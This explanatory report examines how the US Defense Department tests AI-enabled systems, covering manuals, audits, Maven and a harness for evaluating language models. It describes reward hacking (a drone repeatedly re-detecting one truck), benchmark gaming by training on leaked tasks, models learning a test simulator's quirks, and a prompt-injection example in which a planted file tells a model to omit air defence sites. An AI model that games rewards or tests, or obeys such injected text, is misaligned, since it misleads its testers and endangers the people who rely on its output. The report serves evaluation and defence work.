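The manual requires test agencies to evaluate how people and the system work together. The measures include usability, response time, how often the system performs its tasks correctly, and how often it performs unintended tasks. They also include workload, which the manual defines as how much work the system can handle. This probably covers the operator's workload too, because "system" includes the human elsewhere in the same list. The AI office is clearer on this point and advises testers to measure workload on ordinary days and under abnormal conditions, as far as safety allows.

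An analyst using the vehicle finder may manage easily with ten boxes an hour but fall behind when the drone passes a town and the model draws 200. Testers can create that peak in a simulator and record how many boxes the analyst judges correctly, how long each judgement takes, and how demanding the analyst finds the work. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include tracking where the analyst looks.

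An operator should also be able to predict what the system will do. The AI office advises testers to examine operators' *mental models*, or ideas of how the system works, and to see how well these predict its behaviour. For example, testers could show an analyst 40 images and ask which vehicles the model will miss. They should choose 20 images on which the model succeeds and 20 on which it fails, because if it succeeded on 36 of the 40, an analyst could be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting success, without understanding the model at all.

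Noticing unexpected behaviour and reacting to it are part of the governable principle, and testers can plant faults to measure both. Suppose the model finds 90 per cent of vehicles and the analyst catches 80 per cent of those it misses, so together they find 98 per cent. If the analyst comes to rely on the model's boxes and catches only 20 per cent of the missed vehicles, together they find 92 per cent. The share of vehicles they miss rises from 2 to 8 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

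The AI office's framework covers 13 such concepts, grouped by whether they affect how people understand the situation, make decisions or act. It recommends that testers do more than ask people in order to measure their awareness of the situation, and that they assess training with representative troops instead of engineers or specially selected crews. For two of the 13, explanations and emergent behaviour, the office found no ready-made measures. The developmental test office agrees that measures of teamwork are incomplete. Testers can measure a person's stress and a computer's processing capacity with established methods, but researchers know much less about how either affects the performance of the person and computer together.

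### Does a trust questionnaire predict reliance?

Trust in a system is useful only when it matches what the system can do. The AI office distinguishes trust from *reliance*, which means using the system under risk. An analyst who relies heavily on the vehicle finder in the desert but checks all its results in snow may be showing better judgement than one who trusts it equally in both.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published a questionnaire for measuring trust, the Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in 2020. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and the other five concern performance, such as "The system helps me achieve my goals". Scores range from 1 to 7. In independent samples of civilians and people affiliated with the military, the answers formed these same two groups and predicted scores on theoretically related measures.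 This is good evidence that the questionnaire measures something consistent.

It is weaker evidence that people will act on their answers. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested this for the operational test office with 294 people recruited online. Participants had to send bullets to soldiers and empty cartridge cases to a warehouse. They could sort each item themselves or leave it to an automated assistant called Helper. Helper was right 90 per cent of the time for half the participants and 60 per cent for the others. In each group, about half read an explanation of how Helper worked.

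Participants first decided item by item. They then had to choose between Helper and manual sorting for four items at once, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. They completed TOAST before training and after each of these two stages. Trust in the 60 per cent version fell after the first stage, while trust in the 90 per cent version stayed about the same. Trust in both versions fell after the second stage.

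The final TOAST scores did not predict how people's choices changed with the penalty. The correlation was −0.03, and with 294 people, a true correlation stronger than about 0.15 in either direction is unlikely. The experiment may still have missed a real connection between trust and reliance. Each person made at most 15 choices in the second stage, which gives only a rough measure of their reliance. The penalties had little effect on the group, with the average share choosing manual sorting varying only between 56 and 69 per cent. Losing points in an online game is a mild risk, and 120 people left the experiment early, most of them from the group that had to read the explanation.

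Porter and Fealing nonetheless conclude that wider use of TOAST would help researchers predict how people will accept new systems. Their result gives little support for that use. A tester can reasonably use the questionnaire to find out whether analysts think they understand the vehicle finder, then compare their answers with how many of the planted faults they catch. An analyst who claims to know the model's limits but fails to notice most of the vehicles it misses needs better training or a different display.

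Researchers are also trying to tie such questions more closely to particular tasks. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) reports a pilot of a measure called responsivity, with questions about a specific machine doing a specific job. Scores were higher and less scattered when the researchers made the system more responsive, as expected if the measure works. But these are initial findings, and some participants appeared to have copied and pasted their answers, so the measure isn't ready to be used to decide whether a military system passes.

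### Which of these documents are binding?

The armed services and the rest of the department must follow the manual within its scope, but the two developmental guidebooks are not binding. The February edition offers guidance to government test teams, and the September edition states that it "is not a directive". The AI office's frameworks are also advice, intended to help testers write and assess a test strategy. Under the manual, the office has the power to set policy on how AI-enabled systems demonstrate the ethical principles, but its task on testing in general is only to issue guidance and best practices.

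Advice can become binding if a program writes it into a contract or test strategy. If a contract requires a model to pass specified metamorphic tests before delivery, the government can reject one that hasn't. In 2024, the AI office listed this kind of change, turning best practices into policy, as a way to strengthen testers' position.

One supposedly binding requirement depends on a debatable reading of DoD Instruction 5000.61. The February guidebook says the instruction requires verification, validation and accreditation of AI models and their data. But the instruction concerns modelling and simulation, and the guidebook also warns that "model" means something different in machine learning. A program manager could argue that the instruction covers a simulator used to test the vehicle finder but not the vehicle finder itself. A clear sentence in a binding instruction on developmental testing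 would settle the question. The department was preparing a new instruction in February 2025, but the September guidebook still listed the 2020 one among current policies.

Much of the guidance overlaps. The manual, the February guidebook and the AI office's framework all call for model cards and data cards, and all want testing to continue after fielding. This repetition does little harm beyond the reading time, because a program that prepares a thorough model card can use it for all three. The differences are more likely to cause trouble:

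- On testing the model by itself, the AI office is firmer than the manual. It holds that models must undergo testing, and that stand-alone tests should come before integration. The manual leaves the particular tests optional.
- On designed experiments, the AI office recommends them for mission-informed testing but accepts that AI may require unusual designs, with more runs in conditions where training data was thin. The developmental test office puts more weight on what such experiments cannot find.
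- On reliability, the AI office uses the conventional definition, the probability that a system performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. The developmental test office considers the usual failure statistics inadequate for learned models and wants programs to define new measures and keep the full history of results.

The documents also differ in scope. The manual excludes reinforcement learning. The February guidebook gives it some attention and advises testers to look for *reward hacking*, in which software earns its numerical reward without doing the intended task. For example, a search drone rewarded for each detection might fly back and forth over the same truck, adding a detection each time. The September guidebook covers such a drone however its developers trained it. The most relevant test guidance for the drone's flight software is therefore in the guidebooks,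 which the program does not have to follow.

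## What have the armed services done in practice?

The armed services do most of the testing that the Pentagon's manuals and guidebooks describe. The best-documented part of their work is how and when testers join a program. Accounts of the AI projects often come from the people who build or buy the systems, and tend to describe what a system did rather than how often it was wrong.

| Service | Test organisation | Type of testing | An AI project in that service |
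|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Army Test and Evaluation Command | Developmental and operational | Sensors for the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle |
| Navy | Operational Test and Evaluation Force | Operational | Target recognition on uncrewed vessels |
| Air Force | Air Force Test Center | Developmental | Air-combat software in the X-62A |
| Air Force | Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center | Operational | Uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters |
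| Marine Corps | Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity | Operational | AI agents for battalions and smaller units |

The last column gives an example project from the work reaching each service. The organisation in the same row may not have completed a test of that project.

### How are the test organisations preparing?

GAO auditors visited the Army command, the Navy force and the Air Force Test Center for *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025, GAO-26-107009). The agency plans they reviewed all predate the 2024 manual and focus mostly on modernising staff skills, digital tools and test facilities.

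The Army command has built digital models of its vehicle test ranges. Its officials told the auditors that they can repeat a test far more often in a model than on the ground, and can add weather that the range doesn't have that day. Testers could, for example, try the vehicle finder in simulated snow in July. These are the officials' own descriptions of the benefits, and simulated snow helps only if an AI model responds to it as it would to real snow. The command has also run an event that combined real and virtual equipment at sites across the country.

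The Army's test policy dates from June 2018, before the Pentagon created its current acquisition pathways. A draft replacement would provide for continuous operational testing, but officials could not say when they would publish it. According to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, the Army plans to equip the XM30 with sensors that use AI to find and track enemy drones in real time. Testers would want access to the developer's images of drones and birds. But Army testers told GAO that they are sometimes involved too late to get their data needs into the contract, and then have to ask the program manager for the data.

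The Navy operational testers' January 2022 roadmap covers adaptive testing, better cyber testing, work with outside partners and how the command is run. Navy officials also described a digital test plan that is faster to write. They said most programs contact them readily, while others wait until they have solved their technical problems. The testers generally don't help write acquisition strategies. If the Navy's target-recognition software followed that pattern, the vendor might have settled its data rights before an operational tester saw the contract.

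Navy and Air Force officials also raised the problem that testers have no money of their own to invest in digital tools and depend on programs to pay for them. A poorly funded program's model may therefore get weaker testing than an equally risky model in a well-funded program. The Pentagon has a central fund for test facilities, but its projects must benefit more than one service.

According to a report, the Marine Corps is trying out AI agents that help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with their headquarters. Trials by future users can show a lot about how useful a system is, but they don't replace an evaluation by the service's independent test activity. GAO did not visit that activity, so its findings on the Navy's testers may not apply there.

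Air Force developmental testers said that getting a contractor's data and digital models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. They also described a habit of withholding findings from programs until the test report was signed. That delay might be tolerable for a machined part, but a contractor can retrain a vehicle-detection model several times in a month, so a report that arrives three months late may describe a version that has since been replaced.

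### Do test policies suit systems that keep changing?

GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four leading practices, drawn from its earlier work on how successful companies develop products:

- *Early involvement.* Testers help write the acquisition strategy, including the terms on which they get data and digital tools.
- *Iterative testing.* Test plans follow repeated cycles of design and testing, which lead first to a basic version that users would find worth having.
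- *Modern design tools.* Testers use *digital twins*, virtual copies of a system that engineers update with data from the real one, and *digital threads*, which connect its design, test and maintenance records.
- *User feedback.* An agreement sets out how users will comment throughout testing.

None of these is specific to AI, but a learned component needs them more than most equipment does, because its developer can change it often and each change makes earlier test results out of date.

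| Practice | Developmental test policy | Operational test policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testers contribute to the acquisition strategy | Software and middle-tier pathways | All pathways |
| Test plans are iterative | Software pathway | Software pathway |
| Testers use digital twins | Some software programs must consider it | Mentioned, with no rule on testers' access |
| Users give feedback during testing | Urgent pathway | Urgent pathway |

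The policies fell furthest short on the major capability pathway, which most large weapons use, and on the faster middle tier. Together these account for most spending on weapons. If the Air Force bought the drone with the vehicle finder as a major weapon, the policies would not require an iterative test plan for the drone, even though its model might change every month. If the Air Force bought the same model separately as software, they would. (All programs must test cybersecurity iteratively.)

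The auditors also examined documents from eight weapon programs, including the T-7A training aircraft, the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft and the Ford-class aircraft carrier. They found no evidence that any program had applied the practices in testing. Officials from nearly half of the programs said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, and some had formed their test team only after writing it. Eight programs chosen by auditors can't represent the whole department, but the findings match what testers in all three military departments said.

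GAO made 13 recommendations:

| Addressed to | Agreed | Partly agreed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's test offices | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The Pentagon's acquisition office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Army | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Air Force | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Navy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The count overstates how favourable the response was. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations addressed to it, but for two it cited policy that the auditors had already read and found insufficient. The Navy refused to require user agreements, arguing that its policy already has programs consult fleet operators when choosing what to measure. GAO replied that consulting users about measures is not the same as an agreement to hear from them throughout testing.

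Much also depends on the only recommendation made to the acquisition office. The test offices say they lack the authority to make programs consult testers on acquisition strategies until that office changes its policy. The Navy is waiting for the same change.

The department and the Navy objected that the auditors had unfairly blamed testing for late weapons. The auditors denied intending this and clarified the text. In their view, programs start with optimistic assumptions that testing then exposes. In 2025, major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years in 2019.

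Two changes came too late for GAO to assess in its audit. In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered a faster acquisition system with less oversight of testing. A week after GAO published its report, section 218 created the alternative pathway for new software programs. The pathway's single test strategy and continuous data collection resemble the iterative testing that GAO wanted. However, the pathway also removes the Director's power to approve test plans, a change GAO had not recommended.

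### The Air Force's experience since 2023

The Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for advice on AI testing before most of the current guidance existed. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, published in 2023, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. It recommended putting a general or senior civilian in charge of AI testing, with the authority to make changes.

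Since then, the Pentagon has supplied much of the missing process by issuing a binding manual for supervised learning and guidebooks for developmental testers. The study is therefore out of date on the available guidance, but its concern with organisation is less dated. As of late 2025, the Air Force was still revising its own test policy, and testers still depended on acquisition officials to negotiate for a contractor's models.

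The Air Force has flown machine-learning software in the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that its test pilot school uses to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the project. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 flights with AI agents that had learned air combat, and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. They started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were on board and, according to DARPA and the Air Force, never had to take over during the dogfights.

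The flights showed that learned software could control a fighter at close quarters without an accident, but they are weaker evidence of reliability. Twenty-one flawless flights by one fixed version would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, failure rates above about 13 per cent. The team kept changing the software, however, so no single version is likely to have flown that many times. These figures also don't measure how well the agents fought.

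The safety pilots could recognise danger and take control, which is the dependable autopilot's job in runtime assurance. The Air Force now wants to buy aircraft that will have nobody on board to do that. ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI From the Battlefield to the Back Office* describes plans for more than 150 combat-capable uncrewed aircraft by the end of the decade, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes nearly $1 billion for them. If their makers train the flight software by reinforcement learning, the 2024 manual's procedures for AI won't cover it.

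In 2025, the Air Force also held experiments called DASH, in which industry software generated solutions to battlefield problems. Two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour. ExecutiveGov quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force's work on battle management, saying that the output would let commanders carry out several attacks at once. He expected the next experiment to help show the risks, gains and losses of each option.

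A tester would need to know those risks first. A commander has no use for 300 options if most would send aircraft without enough fuel, and reading them all could take longer than planning by hand. Suppose experienced planners check 15 solutions to each of 20 problems and find 90 per cent of the 300 workable. If the solutions were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way. But a system that misunderstands a problem will probably get many of its solutions to that problem wrong. If agreement among solutions to the same problem is 0.2, on the scale used earlier for images from one flight, the 300 solutions count as only about 79 independent ones, and the margin rises to nearly seven points. Testing more problems would therefore narrow the margin more than checking more solutions to each one.

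### Maven's spread to new missions

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known use of image recognition, dates from 2017. Its software detects and identifies objects in images and video so that analysts can look where something unusual is happening. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, now combines these detections with other intelligence and military data on one screen.

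Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands were using Maven to analyse intelligence and operations by September 2026. In the first days of the war with Iran, it helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The department was also finding uses for it in logistics, supply chains and budgeting. The Marine Corps' expanded access took effect on 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*.

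Heavy use shows that commanders find the system valuable, but not how many vehicles the detector misses or how many sheds it marks as vehicles. Strikes provide some evidence on false alarms if someone later examines what was hit, but none on missed launchers. Testers could measure both kinds of error with a withheld set of images from the same region.

Each new use should also prompt a decision about whether to retest, because the 2024 instruction lists a change of mission as an example trigger. Passing a test for showing analysts where to look does not establish that a tool can rank targets or forecast ammunition stocks. Even if the detector is the same, different people use its output and errors have different consequences.

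On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon and military leaders to make the system a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A program of record normally has a regular place in the budget and an accountable program office. Section 218's test rules cover software programs that began on or after 18 December 2025, and lawyers could dispute whether they apply to a system that has roots in 2017 but becomes a formal program in 2026.

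### What did operational testing cover in fiscal 2025?

The public record of operational testing is organised by program, which makes machine-learning components hard to find. The operational test office (DOT&E) oversaw 173 systems and approved 87 test plans in the year to 30 September 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The report has entries for the F-35 fighter, a chemical agent detector and many radars and missiles, but none named for Maven or the Air Force's uncrewed fighter companions. A listed radar or jammer could still contain a machine-learning component that the entry's title doesn't mention.

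The overall results give some idea of how well AI-enabled systems are likely to be tested. The office judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the lower ratings included early fielding without operational tests and test equipment that differed from what troops received. Retraining a model after its test would also give troops a different system from the one tested.

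Of the 11 systems the office could judge, it found only four operationally effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, chance alone would produce a result that low about one year in five. The figure also does not measure AI-enabled systems separately.

The office turned down one test plan and one master plan that year because neither program had the resources to check the simulations its tests relied on. Testers of AI systems are likely to face this problem often, because they have to simulate rare and dangerous conditions, and checking a simulator against reality costs money.

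DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists what the ranges lack. For autonomous systems, the office wants a credible synthetic range where testers can run the real software or hardware in simulated combat conditions. It also wants places where several uncrewed systems can operate together safely, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments to record what happens.

Some of the shortages are of copies and simulations of enemy equipment. Ranges need enough realistic, movable copies of air defence vehicles, with the right coatings, camouflage and decoys. Without them, testers of a system that finds vehicles might have to use American trucks under American netting, which the developer probably also photographed to train it. Validated simulations of enemy weapons are also scarce. For operational tests, recent Navy electronic warfare programs had only two threat models that intelligence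 agencies had validated. If AI developers and testers had to share so few simulations, an AI model could learn the quirks of the ones used to test it.

The office also needs experts in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It plans to study which skills the test workforce lacks. In fiscal 2025, it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

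### What can ten answers show?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published in October 2026, examines AI projects more directly. It concerns what the Pentagon calls responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set six tenets for this work, separate from the five ethical principles. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. A later plan turned them into 64 tasks, of which 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

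The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the services, on ten selected uses of AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that most reported at least initial steps towards oversight and applying the tenets. Besides the Army, Navy and Marine Corps projects already mentioned, the uses included a Space Force tool for telling disguised weapons from space debris and a special operations system that lets air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together.

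KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives three of the results. For each one, the last column below adds a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share among all AI uses, calculated as if GAO had drawn the ten at random.

| Answer | Officials out of 10 | Range if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26 to 88% |
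| Requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 | 12 to 74% |
| Did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 | 7 to 65% |

The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. Even if GAO had sampled these at random, the number with identified risks could be anywhere between about 100 and 330. The uncertainty is larger because GAO chose uses to show a variety of projects, and its selection could easily contain a higher share of new or ambitious ones than the department as a whole.

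The answers are also hard to interpret. The six teams that identified risks may have done their work properly. Some of the other four could be more worrying, if they found no risks because they never looked. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may run a neglected project, or one too new to have a test strategy. KJZZ cites Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying that some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

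The finding on requirements is probably the most useful for testers, because they test against requirements. If a requirement for the vehicle finder gives a recall figure but doesn't mention monitoring, the contractor can meet it with a model that nobody can monitor in the field. The four officials did not necessarily break a rule, though, since Czyz described the tenets as coming from "a memo" and not "a department instruction".

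At least three projects had an official who could not say whether monitoring would continue, although the tenets encourage it and the manual requires a monitoring plan for the systems it covers. The ten answers show that this problem exists, but not how common it is. To find out, GAO could ask all 378 projects whether they have a monitoring plan and who will act when monitoring detects a problem. Auditors could then check a random sample of the answers against the plans.

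## How are generative models tested, given that the manual excludes them?

GAO examined AI uses that included agentic AI, software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. Most such agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Language models are a form of generative AI, so the 2024 manual doesn't apply to them. The Pentagon has instead issued advice, run pilot exercises and asked industry for common test software.

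### Why do language models fit the manual's method badly?

An intelligence cell might use a language model to turn 40 patrol reports into a one-page brief for a commander. Testers can't check the brief against a stored answer, as they can when a vision model draws a box around a truck, because two good briefs may not share a single sentence. They have to agree on what a good brief contains, then have someone read each one.

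Testers can still use precision and recall in an adapted form. If the reports contain 20 facts that the commander needs and the brief gives 18, its recall is 90 per cent. If two of its 25 statements have no basis in the reports, its precision is 92 per cent. Neither figure reflects that inventing a statement about a minefield is more serious than inventing one about the weather, so testers also have to grade errors by their consequences.

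Expert readers are slow and expensive, so using a second language model as a grader is attractive. Suppose 5 per cent of briefs contain a serious error, and the grader flags 80 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the sound briefs. It will flag 8.75 per cent of all briefs, and more than half of those flags will be mistaken. Experts therefore need to check a sample of its results.

A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually chooses among likely words partly at random. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for testing that accounts for this variation in a controlled environment, and warns that a tool may need guardrails in the software around the model. If a model misstates a casualty figure in 5 per cent of runs on the same reports, a single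 run will probably miss the fault. Testers need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Errors can build up when an agent takes many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time, if its errors are independent. It may notice and fix some of them, so testers should run whole tasks instead of multiplying single-step scores. They also need a copy of the supply database or e-mail system, because an agent using the real one could mistakenly order the wrong ammunition.

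The vehicle finder does one task, but a general-purpose language model may draft contracts in one office and compare battle plans in another. Flawless trials on contracts are little evidence of how well the model compares battle plans. Testing ten uses at 299 trials each would take 2,990 trials, and testers would have to repeat them all for the vendor's next version.

The vendor usually keeps the model's weights and training data secret. If it also runs the model on its own computers, it can replace the version that the testers examined. Testers also can't confirm that their test data is absent from the training data, which may include much of the public internet. New questions written from classified reports are less likely to appear there, provided the vendor can't read them.

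### The AI office's guidance and toolkit

The Pentagon spent 16 months on studies and experiments before it began to embrace generative AI in December 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024). That month the AI office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, published a toolkit for leaders of generative AI projects.

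CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) presents the toolkit as a way to apply the department's earlier memorandum on governing generative AI. The toolkit takes much of its content from the Responsible AI Toolkit and covers each stage of a project's development. It includes questions for the project's leaders and 33 additional tools for risks specific to generative AI.

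One new part is a guide for deciding whether a project needs generative AI. For counting trucks in images, a supervised detector, which the manual covers, would be better, and an ordinary program can add up a unit's ammunition without making up figures. Rejecting a poor use at this stage avoids the need to test it.

The office describes the toolkit as a technical resource for a "federated approach", in which each part of the department develops and governs its own projects. This approach does not guarantee that anyone outside a project will check its leaders' answers. The office also promised regular updates, but it is unclear whether it has released any since version 1.0.

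More recently, the AI office's policy branch has used "sandboxes", in which several agencies compare uses of AI with existing policy. Officials told GAO that these are meant to reveal policy gaps, risks, and problems with safety or performance. The sandboxes could help the department decide what to include in a future manual for generative models.

### What did the medical red-teaming find?

*Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In spring 2024, the AI office held a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot that offered a financial bounty. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a second pilot on language models in military medicine, which the office announced as complete on 2 January 2025.

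OrangeSlices' *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that more than 200 people took part in the pilot, including clinicians and health analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot, and recorded over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

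That is about four findings per participant, but it isn't a failure rate, because the total depends on how many questions people asked, how hard they tried to provoke faults and how often they reported the same one. MeriTalk calls the findings "vulnerabilities" without the word "potential", which makes the result sound firmer than it does in the AI office's own description.

The pilot's main strength was probably its choice of participants. A nurse will notice if a summary of a patient's notes leaves out a penicillin allergy, but a computer security specialist may not, because the summary can still be fluent and accurate in what it includes. Testing the intelligence brief would require experienced analysts for the same reason.

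Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department plans to turn the results into repeatable test datasets for later language models. Testers could then run the questions behind all 800 findings on each new model overnight. Passing would show that a model avoids those faults, but finding new ones would still require new people.

The AI office has hired companies to try out agents as well. Agile Defense (2026) announced a one-year prototype contract, initially worth $2 million, to build agents for administrative work and assess how useful they are in practice. Such a trial can show whether agents save staff time, but it doesn't meet the standard for independent verification and validation because the company is assessing workflows it built itself.

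### Mystic Depot

On 11 March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organisation that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a more permanent solution and gave them until 24 March to respond. The unit wants an *evaluation harness*, software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results, as well as methods for creating *benchmarks*, or sets of tasks with scoring rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in the project, called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the notice: "The Government intends to use this harness across multiple programs."

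The harness must connect to any vendor's model through a common interface. Peck, in Military Times, quotes the condition that there be "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Giving every model the same instructions can still favour one whose developer happened to train it on that style of instruction. Letting each vendor write its own instructions would avoid this, but the score would then also measure the effort the vendor put into writing them. Testers could report scores from both methods.

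The software has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Testing on an air-gapped computer keeps secret questions from the vendor. But the vendor must first supply a copy of the model that runs there, and testers have to make sure troops will use the same version.

The notice also requires testers to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, to find out whether, in the words Peck quotes, "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Suppose analysts identify the main threat in 800 of 1,000 scenarios, a model does so in 880, and analysts with the model do so in 840. Without the AI-only group, the trial would look like a success. The AI-only result shows that the analysts overruled correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, so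 their training or display would need improvement.

The harness must also simulate bad communications in a way that testers can repeat. An agent might send a request for 500 shells, lose its connection before the confirmation arrives, and send the request again. Testers could cut the link at the same moment for each model and count how many shells it orders.

The harness must automate red-teaming by running hostile prompts and known attack patterns. One such pattern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, an enemy could leave behind a file with instructions to omit air defence sites from the model's summary. Software can try thousands of variations of this attack on every new version of the model, but people still have to invent attacks that aren't already known.

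The benchmarks have to be hard for vendors to game. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of new tasks, but its developer has obtained 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and trained the model to solve all 100. The model will score 76 per cent. Keeping tasks secret and replacing them regularly makes this harder to do.

ExecutiveGov adds that vendors must set performance baselines with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government can keep a copy of such a model unchanged for years, so if the model's score rises by five points after an update to the benchmark, the benchmark has become easier. The tasks must also distinguish between levels of performance, because a test on which every model scores 98 per cent doesn't help anyone choose one.

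The harness would remove much of the repeated work in testing generative models and keep monitoring them as vendors release new ones. Its independence would depend on who runs it and who can stop a program after a bad score. No contract award or test result from Mystic Depot appears to be public.

### Who will set a common standard?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It proposes a benchmarking hub led by the AI office and the Defense Innovation Unit. Mystic Depot could supply the hub's tools, but the benchmarks would be enforceable only if a rule barred the department from fielding models that fail them.

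Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team for AI model assessment and oversight by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to develop a standard assessment framework, and vendors may release several generations of models before then.

Section 218 of the same act has a more immediate effect because it lets a new program that buys an agent as software use the alternative pathway. Such a program may therefore have neither AI-specific test procedures nor a dedicated operational test.

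Civilian agencies could take over some of the general testing. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced a platform for evaluating models in selected areas, using data reserved for testing (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The Pentagon would still need its own tests for military tasks and classified data.

### The 30-day target

The department wants to field new models much faster than it has written rules for testing them. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), signed on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the AI office to arrange with vendors a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

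The strategy requires a schedule that makes it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days, but it doesn't order every unit to adopt every model. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the requirement slightly more strictly, as a mandate to deploy the models within that time. The strategy also makes the 30-day schedule "a primary procurement criterion", so vendors have a strong reason to meet it.

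The other primary criterion in the strategy is model objectivity, and the AI office had 90 days to establish benchmarks for it. Hegseth wants models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. A benchmark for this needs questions whose answers the testers can defend, and a model could score well on it and still be unable to summarise patrol reports.

The strategy also calls for measuring how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions, and it bases future funding mainly on these measures. Mission impact could capture what operational testers care about. Usage is weaker evidence, because analysts may rely every day on a model whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

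The strategy lists testing among its "blockers", and a new board may waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech quoted by Air University, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

### Which of the manual's steps fit into 30 days?

The Director normally receives a test plan at least 30 days before the test. If the Pentagon extended the manual to language models, a team that waited for a model's release before sending its plan would not start testing until the day the model was due in service. The Director could avoid this delay by approving one plan in advance for a series of models.

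With that settled, the main steps compare as follows:

| Step | Does it fit? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the model on withheld tasks | Yes | Tasks, graders and scoring rules must be ready before the release |
| Comparing it with the previous version | Yes | Testers must have kept the old version's outputs |
| Trying known attacks on its inputs | Yes | Software can run these, but inventing new attacks takes longer |
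| Completing model and data cards | Partly | The vendor must disclose how it trained the model |
| Testing it with the surrounding software | Partly | A stable interface helps, but agents need copies of the systems they control |
| Trials with operators | Partly | Trained people must be available at once |
| Testing for data poisoning | No | Testers need the training data or new training runs |
| A full operational test | Rarely | A unit, a test area and realistic opponents must all be free that month |
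| Measuring drift | No | The evidence comes from months of use |

An operator trial needs about 200 cases with the model and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in analysts' accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent. At half an hour per case, ten analysts could finish in two and a half days. Testers would need more cases to allow for similarities among each analyst's answers. Even then, the trial wouldn't show whether analysts stop checking the model's answers after three months of good results.

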